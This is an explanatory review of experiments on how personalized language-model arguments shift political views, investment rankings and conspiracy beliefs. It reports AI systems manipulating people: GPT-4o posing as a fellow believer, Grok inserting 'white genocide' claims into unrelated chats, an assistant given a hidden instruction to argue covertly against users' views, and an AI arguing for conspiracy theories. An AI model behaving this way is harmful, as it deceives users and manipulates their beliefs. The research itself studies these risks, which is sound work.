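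### Can reframing bridge political divides?

Willer told Stanford News that morality can divide people politically but "can also be a bridge" when a position connects to the audience's own convictions. Models could help people make such arguments, which they rarely make themselves, as the same-sex marriage arguments showed. A liberal could ask a model for a patriotic argument and then decide whether she finds it honest.

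Someone who asks a model to reframe an argument for conservatives might not learn much about them. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) studied an educational app that teaches people about the range of ethical concerns others have, then assesses whether they can reframe an argument themselves. This is slower than asking a model, but it addresses the empathy gap directly, whereas a model can supply the argument without narrowing that gap.

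A persuader can honestly say "this policy follows from what you care about" without sharing the concern, provided that the policy does follow. So reframing isn't necessarily insincere, though some people object to it because the persuader may not hold the values it appeals to. Pretending to hold them is different. In one of Crabtree's example conversations, GPT-4o wrote "For those of us who believe in compassion and fairness" before suggesting that the person contact lawmakers. The appeal to fairness could be made without that phrase, which presents a program as a fellow believer and invites trust that the argument doesn't justify.

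Reframing can also reinforce stereotypes, for instance if a model sends every conservative an argument about the flag. A model could avoid this by using each person's own values instead of their party's average, but it would first have to learn them. Asking about values takes time away from the argument, as in the UK trial, and measuring them beforehand means collecting sensitive information. A persuader could instead do without a profile by offering several moral reasons and letting readers decide which matter to them.

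A more serious objection is that moral arguments can make compromise harder. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. Moral messages, such as those about harm or unfairness, turned people against the technologies but also made them see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong. The third experiment also measured willingness to compromise, which moral messages reduced.

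These messages were not matched to each reader's values, and the topics were new technologies on which few people had settled views. An appeal to a value that both sides share might not harden positions in the same way. Kodapanakkal and colleagues also found that practical messages about cost and inefficiency persuaded people while making them see the issue less as a moral one. For someone who wants a compromise on heat-pump subsidies, an argument about heating bills may be safer than one about loyalty or fairness.

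## Why do the largest trials find only a small gain?

Giving a language model a profile of the person it is talking to makes it slightly more persuasive on political issues. In the largest trial, models without a profile moved people 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and a profile added 0.43 points. The GPT-4 debates suggested a gain several times as large, but that experiment was far too small to measure a gain of 0.43 points, and chance may explain most of the difference between the two results.

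### Single messages written by GPT-4

Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested tailored messages without any conversation in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. Their 8,587 American participants first reported ten attributes that campaigns can find in voter databases: age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. GPT-4 then wrote an argument of about 200 words on digital privacy, sanctions on China, support for NATO or renewable energy. About two thirds of participants got a message based on one to nine of their true attributes. The rest got a message based on false attributes, a generic message or, in the control group, no message.

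GPT-4 had instructions to act as a persuasion expert and choose its arguments, tone and style for maximum effect, whether or not it received a profile. This avoids the problem in the debates, where the instructions included a request for persuasive arguments only when they also included a profile.

The table shows how many points each kind of message moved people, compared with the control group.

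| Issue | Generic | True profile | False profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| All four issues | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

Overall, messages based on a true profile did 1.37 points worse than generic ones. This difference could be due to chance, since the reported P-value of 0.226 implies a 95 percent interval from about −3.6 to +0.9 points. A gain of several points therefore looks unlikely, but half a point is quite possible. On China and NATO, tailoring made the messages significantly less persuasive. On renewable energy, no message had much effect, perhaps because support was already very high.

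Messages tailored to true profiles did 1.7 points better than messages tailored to false ones, so a study that had compared only these two would have reported a gain from accurate tailoring. Messages tailored to false profiles did about 3 points worse than a generic message, which is one of the few direct measurements of the effect of a wrong profile. Since true profiles didn't improve on the generic message either, these figures imply that tailoring would not have helped at any level of accuracy.

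Each additional attribute used to tailor a message added an estimated 0.13 points, which is consistent with no effect, and no attribute worked clearly better than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or older more than younger people, but age was the only one of six characteristics tested that stood out, so the difference may be due to chance.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the same argument on these issues may work best for nearly everybody, as in the lower half of the heat-pump table. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what particular groups believe, or have written as if every member held the group's average view. The last problem could explain why tailoring sometimes backfired, since people may resent a message written for a stereotype.

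The tailoring was also hard to notice. When the researchers asked who would find the message persuasive, people who received a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely to say someone somewhat similar to themselves than people who received a generic one. Hackenburg and Margetts conclude only that microtargeting is not guaranteed to make current models more persuasive.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from two studies of controversial American issues. A generic message, messages customized to the reader, and interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder about the issue were all about equally persuasive. One of the interactive versions used motivational interviewing, a counseling technique that draws out a person's own reasons for changing. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence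 reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), it was often the least effective approach, like deep canvassing in the UK trial.

### The UK trial

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 42,357 people held about 91,000 conversations with 19 language models. The usual figure of 76,977 participants is higher because it counts people once for each study they joined. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 political positions. The models ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3.

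Before each conversation, participants answered three questions about the position and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly gave the model a profile in about half of the conversations. They used three methods:

- **Prompting.** In study 1, the model's instructions included the person's starting score and written explanation, and told the model to use them to tailor its replies.
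- **Fine-tuning.** In study 2, the researchers trained open models further on about 9,000 especially persuasive conversations from study 1. In roughly half of these, the model had known the person's starting score and explanation.
- **A reward model.** In studies 2 and 3, a version of GPT-4o trained to predict persuasion scored 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the participant saw the best one. In the personalized conversations, it took the profile into account.

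The profiles in studies 2 and 3 added each person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, how confident they were in their view, and how much the issue mattered to them.

The table shows the personalization gain in every combination the researchers analyzed. "Open" models are those the researchers trained to hold conversations, and "developer" models are those they used as companies released them.

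| Study | Models | Added to the prompt | Gain in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Open | Nothing | 0.06 | −0.54 to 0.66 |
| 1, first conversation | Developer | Nothing | −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.65 |
| 1, second conversation | Developer (GPT-4o) | Nothing | 0.62 | 0.23 to 1.01 |
| 2 | Open | Nothing | 0.25 | −0.43 to 0.93 |
| 2 | Open | Fine-tuning | 0.02 | −0.81 to 0.85 |
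| 2 | Open | Reward model | 0.89 | 0.02 to 1.77 |
| 2 | Open | Both | 0.94 | 0.06 to 1.81 |
| 2 | Developer | Nothing | −0.20 | −1.55 to 1.16 |
| 2 | Developer | Reward model | 0.78 | −0.60 to 2.17 |
| 3 | Developer | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.12 to 1.42 |
| 3 | Developer | Reward model | 0.35 | −0.32 to 1.01 |
| All | | | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

Hackenburg and colleagues write that the gain never exceeds 1 point, which is true of the estimates. But several of the intervals extend well beyond 1 point, so a particular method could be better than its estimate suggests.

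The pooled gain of 0.43 points is the safest figure to use, because the eleven estimates in the table vary about as much as they would if that were the true gain in every row (a standard test of heterogeneity gives 10.0, and chance alone would give about 10). The four combinations with a reward model have a higher average gain, weighted by precision, than the other seven (0.67 points compared with 0.36). But that difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that reward models make better use of a profile.

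A gain of 0.43 points is an increase of about 5 percent on the 8.5 points that models achieved without a profile. Other changes did more:

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Giving the model a profile | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to developer models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computation in initial training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to lead with facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
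| Having GPT-4o hold a conversation instead of writing a 200-word message | 2.94 |
| Replacing the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the March 2025 version | 3.50 |

Instructing the model to use facts increased persuasion about five times as much as giving it the profile, and it requires no personal data. The largest difference in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o that are probably the same size. That difference therefore seems to come from post-training, which shapes a model's behavior after its initial training on text.

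The estimate for computation is less secure than the others because it comes from a trend across different models. Among developer models alone, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. Size also mattered less when the researchers added a reward model, which raised a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 5.9 points to 9.0, about the same as the older GPT-4o.

*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Rand and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots could change voters' views of candidates and of a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelics. The study recruited thousands of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to PsyPost. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her,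 according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). This is the effect of the whole conversation, so it doesn't show how much tailoring contributed. If a profile added 0.43 points here too, a campaign would still gain far more from getting voters to talk to the chatbot than from adding the profile.

### What an experiment with 150 people per arm can detect

The GPT-4 debates had 150 participants for each kind of opponent. The smallest difference that an experiment with n people per arm can reliably detect, in standard deviations, is

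d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n).

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80 percent chance of crossing it. With 150 people per arm, d is about 0.32.

To compare this with the UK trial, we need to know how much people's answers varied there. The trial's standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 16 points, after accounting for starting attitudes. The gain of 0.43 points is therefore about 0.027 standard deviations, whereas a gain of 0.32 standard deviations would be about 5 points. If the standard deviation were 25 points, the 0.43-point gain would be only 0.017 standard deviations. Even at 16 points, detecting it reliably would take about 22,000 people per arm.

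If the true gain in the debates were also 0.027 standard deviations, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if profiles had no effect. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least 0.23 standard deviations, more than eight times the true gain. About a quarter of the significant results would wrongly suggest that profiles made GPT-4 less persuasive.

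The debates' result is about as large as this predicts for a lucky experiment. People's odds of agreeing with GPT-4 were about 49 percent higher when it had a profile than without one. Dividing the natural logarithm of that odds ratio (1.49) by 1.81, a standard conversion, gives about 0.22 standard deviations, or 3.5 points on the UK trial's scale.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. The UK gain of 0.027 standard deviations would be an odds ratio of about 1.05 in the debates, just inside their 95 percent interval of about 1.02 to 2.2. The true gain in the debates could therefore have been just as small, with the measured gain higher because of who happened to take part. But the UK result is so near the bottom of the interval that the true gain in the debates may well have been larger, so it is worth considering how the experiments differed.

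Pooling the published studies doesn't answer the question either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* includes 12 comparisons between models and humans, but only one involves personalization, and it comes from these same debates.

### How the experiments differed

The best-known figure from the debates, an 81 percent increase in the odds of agreement, was measured against a human opponent, so it isn't comparable with the UK result. The differences below matter only for the much smaller gap that remains when the baseline is GPT-4 without a profile.

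In the debates, GPT-4 had only one or two sentences per stage, so it had to choose its points carefully. In the heat-pump example, a message with room for one reason moves people 4 points if it is generic and 6 if it is tailored. If the message has room for both reasons, and each reader responds only to the one they care about, the generic message also moves everyone 6 points, so a profile adds nothing.

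The models in the UK trial had an average of seven turns, enough to raise several reasons, and GPT-4's 200-word messages also had room for more than one. This explanation therefore fits the results of all three experiments, but it remains a guess because none of them varied the length of the arguments alone.

One possible explanation is that the profiles were too thin. Critics of the experiment with 200-word messages blamed its null result on demographics being too crude. That is a weaker explanation for the UK trial, where models could read people's own accounts of why they held their views. Personalization also helped more in the debates, which used only six facts about each person, fewer than many of the tailored messages did, so thin profiles can't explain that difference. A profile of personality or moral values might still work better, but Matz and colleagues compared personality-matched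 messages with generic ones only for a trip and a pair of sneakers, not for political views.

**Less room for improvement.** The UK trial offers little support for the idea that later models need a profile less than the original GPT-4 did because their generic arguments are already so good. If that were right, profiles should have helped the trial's weaker models most. But without fine-tuning or a reward model, the average gain was 0.14 points for open models and 0.49 for developer models, although this difference could be chance. The models also had plenty of room to improve, since instructing them to use facts made them considerably more persuasive.

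A model without a profile can still adapt to what people tell it. Someone who says that heat pumps are too expensive has revealed much of what a profile would contain, and the model can discuss running costs in its next reply. In study 1, the profile consisted of the person's starting score and their explanation for it, which many people would probably have shared in their first message or two. The 0.43 points therefore measure only the value of knowing these things in advance, rather than the full value of adapting to a person.

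The total effect of adaptation is unclear. Conversations moved people 2.9 to 3.6 points more than 200-word messages written by the same models. Some of that difference may come from responding to individual concerns, but conversations also take longer and can include more facts. To separate these effects, researchers could show some participants the model's side of a conversation with someone else.

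Adaptation also can't be the whole explanation for small gains. GPT-4 can't adjust a single message to the reader's replies, so a profile should have been especially useful there. Yet tailored messages did no better than generic ones in the American experiment with 8,587 people, and Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for them either. The debates were interactive as well, though they gave GPT-4 less opportunity to adapt because they had only three short stages and it wrote its opening without seeing the person's arguments.

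### Do the trials understate what personalization can do?

Hackenburg and colleagues see their result as support for theories in which people respond to political messages in similar ways. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes whether they do as disputed. But the gain could also be small because people respond very differently and the model is bad at working out which argument suits whom.

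In the upper half of the heat-pump table, a model that picked the right argument for 61 percent of people would gain about 0.43 points, while one that always did would gain 2. A trial that measured only the 0.43-point gain couldn't rule out that a better persuader would get much more from the same profiles.

The models may not have made full use of the personal facts they were given. Some of those facts, such as a person's trust in AI or score on a political knowledge quiz, give no reason to choose one argument about housing or defense over another. The published prompt for studies 2 and 3 also lists the facts without instructions for using them. Such instructions could matter a great deal, as they did when a model received heart-rate data. The reward model chose among replies that all followed the same strategy, so it could not, for example, pick a story for one person and statistics for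 another.

The missing instruction probably doesn't explain the small gain. Models in Study 1 were told to use the information, and the average gain there was 0.36 points, compared with 0.49 in the two later studies. The limits on the reward model are a better objection. Hackenburg and colleagues expect a reward model to be more persuasive if it can choose among strategies, and a profile might help it choose. But the existing version already added 2.32 points to the open models, so better replies were available. Giving it the profile as well added only about 0.9 points.

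Tailoring may also help a lot on a few issues and hardly at all on the rest. If it added 4.3 points on one issue in ten and nothing on the others, the average gain would be 0.43. The trial had about 100 conversations per issue, half of them personalized, except in the first conversation of study 1, which used only ten issues. A hundred conversations are too few to tell which issues a profile helps on. Ben Tappin's earlier work with human-made ads found that the benefit of microtargeting depended on the issue.

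A campaign that knew which issues these were could do much better than the average suggests. But it would have to find them by experiment, because guessing is risky. On sanctions against China, GPT-4's tailored 200-word messages were 4.65 points less persuasive than the generic one. A test with 220 people per arm would usually detect a gain of 4.3 points on a single issue, and a national campaign could afford that. It could also spend the money on finding a better generic argument instead. The possibility of large gains on a few issues is a reason to run such tests, but it is too early to expect much from profiles.

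Limited model capability is harder to rule out as an explanation. The newest models in the UK trial date from early 2025, and current models are much better at many tasks that require careful inference. They may also be better at judging what will persuade a particular person. The slightly larger gains among developer models are consistent with that, but too uncertain to establish a trend. If people respond to political arguments in much the same way, even a model that judged each person perfectly would gain little from personalization.

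The trial also tested only short conversations, of at most ten turns, in which the model had only participants' survey answers. An assistant that has helped someone for months may have information about which sources they trust and which arguments they have already rejected, and the person may have come to trust it too. The 0.43-point figure is good evidence about the effect of adding survey answers to a short political conversation, but it doesn't show how persuasive that assistant would be.

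## What does a model change when it tailors, and which changes move people?

A model with a profile of someone can use it to choose arguments, connect an argument to the person's life, change its tone, or answer the reasons the person has given. Most experiments change several of these at once, so a small average gain like the one in the UK trial could be the net result of some changes that help and others that backfire. Two experiments from 2026 tested some of these changes separately. Connecting the argument to people's circumstances helped when those circumstances mattered to the decision, and matching the tone to their personality had no clear effect. Conversations that answer people's own reasons with facts have much larger effects, but nobody has measured how much of the effect comes from the tailoring and how much from the facts.

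### Four things a model can adapt

The pensioner in the heat-pump example could receive any of these changes, or all of them in one reply.

| What changes | Example | Why it might persuade | What would show that it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of argument | Lower bills instead of cleaner air | Relevance: he cares more about bills | People move more than they do after the best single argument for everyone |
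| Link to circumstances | The same argument about bills, applied to a fixed pension | Familiarity: he can easily picture what it means for him | The same argument moves people more with the link than without it |
| Tone | Short, blunt sentences like his own | Similarity: people tend to like those who resemble them | The same content moves people more in their own style than in a neutral one |
| Answer to stated reasons | He says heat pumps fail in cold weather, and the model addresses that | Rebuttal: it removes a reason for his view | A reply to people's own reasons moves them more than equally good facts chosen without them |

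Of the four changes, the choice of argument has been tested least directly. GPT-4's debating style hardly changed when it had a profile of its opponent, which fits with it choosing different arguments instead, but the experiment didn't vary the choice of argument separately.

### Linking a stock to the investor's life

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 Americans with investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, a case for investing and a case against. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued for one of the six possible rankings, and participants ranked the companies again.

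The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the model, with 60 people each. Two versions received facts such as the person's age group, occupation, income, household and values, and had to tie every reply to at least one of them. A reply might say "you'd rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip." Two versions matched their tone to the person's personality scores, for instance by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts, while the other two used a flat tone. All four versions received the person's ranking of the companies and the reasons for it, so the experiment measured what these facts and a matched tone add to a model that can already respond to stated reasons.

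| Version | Share who changed their ranking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 27% |
| Matched tone | 43% |
| Personal circumstances | 55% |
| Both | 63% |

Across the two versions that used personal circumstances, 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent in the other two. The odds of moving further toward the model's ranking were about twice as high with the versions that used personal circumstances (odds ratio 2.04, 95 percent interval 1.23 to 3.38).

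Matching the tone did not bring people any closer to the model's ranking. Rankings changed more often when the tone was matched (53.3 percent compared with 40.8 percent), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. People noticed the matched tone much less than the references to their lives, so stronger tone matching might have a larger effect.

The researchers rotated through all six rankings regardless of who the person was, so the model had to find support for whichever one it was assigned. It could use a long investment horizon as a reason to favor a company in one conversation and to mark it down in another. The model made a ranking assigned in advance look relevant to people's lives, so their shift toward it did not come from the model working out which stocks suited them.

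The experiment did not fully isolate these links, because the person's strongest value and occupation also determined which consideration the model led with, and that is partly a choice of argument. Two other language models judged from the transcripts that all versions covered about the same amount of the evidence, but the emphasis differed.

A bigger reason for caution is that using personal circumstances affected only the rankings. Participants also rated how likely they were to invest in each company, from 0 to 100. During the conversation, the model's top choice gained about 27 points relative to its bottom choice, whether or not the model used personal circumstances. Using them produced a gain of about 0.32 standard deviations on the rankings, and the data make a gain that large on the investment ratings unlikely. The three companies were meant to be about equally attractive, so a slight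 push could reorder them. No real money was involved. Using personal circumstances seems able to tip a close choice, but the experiment gives no sign that it made people more likely to invest.

A gain of 0.32 standard deviations is more than ten times the gain from a profile in the UK political trial. Some of the difference is probably luck, since the study that found the larger gain could reliably detect an effect only if it was a little larger than that. But income and age also matter more for choosing investments than for most political questions.

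### Explaining a flood barrier through someone's job

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) also used GPT-5.4, and found that personal references could make it less persuasive. The 407 British participants read about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to cover them, but this budget would leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterward, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

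The assistant used the same prewritten arguments with everyone. In the personalized versions, it said "Let me explain it based on your background in" followed by the person's job, field of study or hobby, and then explained the arguments with analogies from that background. In the warm versions, it praised the person's questions and added emojis.

| Version | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting |
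|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no personal references | 11.5 points | 60.3% |
| Neutral, personal references | 4.4 points | 54.2% |
| Warm, no personal references | 4.0 points | 57.5% |
| Warm, personal references | 8.2 points | 56.4% |

When the assistant's tone was neutral, personal references reduced its influence on confidence by about 7.6 points, after adjusting for participants' characteristics (95 percent interval 1.0 to 14.2). When the tone was warm, they seemed to increase it by about 4 points, which could be chance. Averaged over both tones, they had no clear effect. Warmth also reduced persuasion by itself, but not when combined with personal references.

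These effects are smaller than the study was designed to detect reliably, and the odd pattern needs to be replicated before anyone relies much on it. It did not appear in people's decisions. More than half of the people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to each of the four assistants, with no significant difference between assistants. The safest reading is that analogies from people's jobs and hobbies did not help.

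Yazan and colleagues suggest that the analogies diluted the argument. The analogies made each answer about 21 words longer without adding anything about the budget, and in the UK trial the more persuasive models included more information. But personalization added the same length in the warm tone, where persuasion didn't fall. The researchers also suggest that references to someone's background clash with a neutral tone or reveal an intention to persuade. The stock experiment is evidence against a general clash, because tailoring to personal circumstances worked there with a flat tone.

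### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments kept the evidence nearly constant and used the same model, so the most likely explanation is how relevant the personal facts were to the decision. Someone who will need her savings in five years has a reason to avoid a risky company. A nurse might understand flood sensors better if the assistant compares them to a heart monitor, but the comparison gives her no reason to think the experts exaggerated the risk.

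Personal reasons were also more relevant to the stock task, because there was no correct ranking and a good choice depended on what the investor wanted. Whether experts have overestimated a risk doesn't depend on who is asking, but the flood assistant might have done better by linking the budget to something the person stood to lose, such as a local service that would get less money.

People noticed the personalization about equally in both experiments, rating how far the model had tailored its replies to them at 5.6 on seven-point scales in each. This counts against blaming the clumsy announcement in the flood experiment for its result, though an announcement might still make tailoring look like a gimmick in a way that a passing reference to someone's income does not.

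Another experiment gives some support to the relevance explanation. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested explanations that matched each person's own criteria for a decision. According to Yazan and colleagues, these explanations raised agreement with the AI's advice in two of three tasks. A direct test would repeat the stock experiment with one group hearing about their finances and another hearing analogies from their hobbies. If the relevance explanation is right, only the references to finances should help.

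### Answering people's own reasons

Some of the largest effects of talking to a language model come from experiments in which the model argues against what the person has just said. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories to describe a theory in their own words and explain what convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then used those explanations to argue against the theory. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect persisted two months later, according to the abstract of their published data.

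The researchers had suspected that earlier corrections failed because they were too shallow and not personal enough. Their 2024 experiment couldn't show whether personalization mattered, because every conversation against a conspiracy theory was tailored. Pennycook told MIT Sloan that evidence matters "so long as it is actually related to people's beliefs". The experiment showed that related evidence works, but it didn't test unrelated evidence.

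In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two follow-up experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing or removing parts of the conversation to see which parts were necessary. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2.

| Experiment | Version | Fall in belief, 0 to 100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
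| 1 | Replies half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | People know the model will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| 1 | No evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only the instruction to avoid evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. The model still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It built as much rapport as the standard model, but that didn't make up for the missing facts.

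The model that only informed people showed much less rapport than the standard one but reduced belief about as much. This fits the stock experiment, in which a matched tone brought people no closer to the model's ranking. The first follow-up experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, though, which is more than half of the whole effect, so rapport or any of the other features might still contribute moderately.

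An AI can also persuade people who don't know it is an AI. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* describes an experiment with 955 people in which the reduction in conspiracy beliefs did not depend on whether the AI was labeled as one.

*Just the Facts* didn't test a version that kept the facts but removed the tailoring. The version without evidence removed both, because a model that can't use evidence or counterarguments also can't rebut what someone has said. Even the single message responded to the person's own account of the theory. It kept about 79 percent of the effect (58 to 101 percent), which suggests that most of the benefit doesn't depend on back-and-forth. This result doesn't show whether a well-written article about the same theory would have worked as well.

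*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to that comparison. The study tested people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 (472 people) or the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people), within days of each event. Some talked to a model that argued against their theory, some read a fixed list of the known facts, and some talked to a model about an unrelated topic.

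Compared with an unrelated conversation, arguing with the model lowered people's belief in their own theory by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. The list of facts lowered it by only about 1 point in each, about 6 points less than the model did.

That advantage isn't all due to tailoring, because the list was not a conversation. If a single tailored message kept 79 percent of the effect here too, it would still beat the list by 4 or 5 points. But the list also gave only the known facts about the event and made no argument, while the model could explain why those facts counted against a plot, or point out that a lack of information isn't evidence of one. In the Trump conversations, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on factual rebuttal and more on urging caution and asking questions than it did with older theories. A better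 comparison would be a generic essay against the most common theories, or a reply the model had written to another believer in the same theory.

Appealing to people's values in a rebuttal doesn't seem to help much. *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. The model fact-checked the claims each person had made, with a focus on either information or the person's values. Both versions lowered belief more than simply telling people that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly.

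The advantage of a tailored conversation over a generic text may also fade. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared personalized AI conversations with textbook passages about false beliefs in education, such as the idea that people learn best in their own "learning style". The conversations did better immediately and after 10 days, but there was no difference between the two groups after two months. A textbook passage may be enough if the goal is for students to drop a myth for good.

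People who changed their minds in *Just the Facts* mostly credited facts and logic tailored to what they had said. That is a reason to test tailoring, but people can be wrong about what persuaded them, and so can researchers who look for patterns afterwards. When Lin, Rand and colleagues analyzed their chatbot conversations with voters, personalization appeared to be the most effective strategy. They then ran an experiment that included a chatbot that didn't personalize, and found no significant difference, according to Yazan and colleagues.

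### Ratings are a poor guide to influence

In the stock experiment, the model's use of personal circumstances changed people's rankings but hardly changed what they thought of the model. They rated the correctness of its advice 5.42 out of 7 when it used their circumstances and 5.38 when it didn't. Ratings of its intelligence and the quality of its responses were also about the same, and people liked it slightly less, though that difference could be chance. The data don't rule out a small improvement in some ratings, including a rise in trust in the model's performance about as large as the effect on rankings.

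More experienced investors rated the model as more ethical and sincere than less experienced investors did, but they seemed to move less toward its ranking. People who started further from the model's ranking thought its advice was less correct but moved more. This makes sense because people who already agreed with the ranking had no room to move toward it. On average, those who disagreed closed about the same share of the gap wherever they started.

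People can also rate an AI more highly for agreeing with them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) compared an AI that argued for conspiracy theories with one that argued against them, using theories that participants already found partly credible. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 compared with 3.84 out of 5) and found that AI more collaborative. It also raised their trust in AI more. Choosing between the two by user ratings would therefore favor the AI that argued for conspiracy theories.

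The same mismatch appears in research on tone. *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025) points out that studies of how an AI words its explanations have mostly measured what people think of the system, and rarely how the wording affects their decisions. In an earlier experiment by Ruijten, described by Rahman and colleagues, people liked a system better when its style matched their personality, but the match didn't make it more persuasive. A dominant style was more persuasive but less liked.

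This is another reason to be cautious about the tailored-ad studies that measured only ratings. Ratings can also understate influence. In the heart-rate experiment, people rated the chatbot much less persuasive once they knew about the monitoring, but it persuaded them about as much as before.

Measuring attitudes only partly solves the problem. In the flood experiment, the four assistants differed in their effect on people's confidence in the experts, but budget approval didn't differ between them. In the stock experiment, rankings changed while investment ratings didn't. A study of advice should therefore record the decision itself before and after the conversation.

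Asking people whether the model influenced them is more informative than asking whether they trust it. In the stock experiment, perceived influence was the only one of eight ratings that clearly rose when the model used personal circumstances, from 4.46 to 5.20 out of 7. But people answered after ranking the companies again, so some may have just noticed that their ranking had changed.

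## Does a familiar assistant sway its users over weeks of ordinary use?

Most experiments so far have involved a single session with an unfamiliar chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave people an assistant to use for about three months. For the last eight weeks, it covertly argued against some users' views on one policy, which shifted those views about a tenth as much as a single open argument did. The experiment didn't test whether having information about users made the assistant more persuasive. Two other trials varied the information a chatbot had or retained about people, with little effect on how they saw the chatbot.

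### Why a single session could mislead in either direction

A single-session study could understate how persuasive a familiar assistant can be. An assistant that has helped the pensioner with his bills all winter may have more information about him than a survey chatbot would, and he may trust it more. It can also bring up heat pumps again next month.

But a single session could also overstate the effect, because it guarantees that the argument takes place. Across all users of an assistant,

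average effect = share who hear the argument × average effect on those who hear it.

Survey experiments pay people to discuss the topic, so every conversation covers it. In ordinary use, the share of conversations that do may be tiny. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with its assistant Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation.

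An assistant could raise politics unprompted, but people may notice and stop using it. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence users without their noticing would have to be much more careful.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search, file uploads and a voice mode. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user chose the advanced option, Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants who already used AI could ask their own assistant to write a "handoff document" listing their preferences and instructions, which the new assistant received as background.

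For the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant through paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant received a hidden instruction to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. The other 1,738 used the same assistant without that instruction, and 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

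The hidden instruction required the assistant to wait until a conversation touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. It could then mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. The team chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is easy to bring up when someone asks about money or work. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

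After eight weeks, all participants rated their agreement with three statements about basic income. Then 632 of them argued about basic income with a separate chatbot inside the survey, while the others chatted about autumn. Everyone then rated the statements again.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
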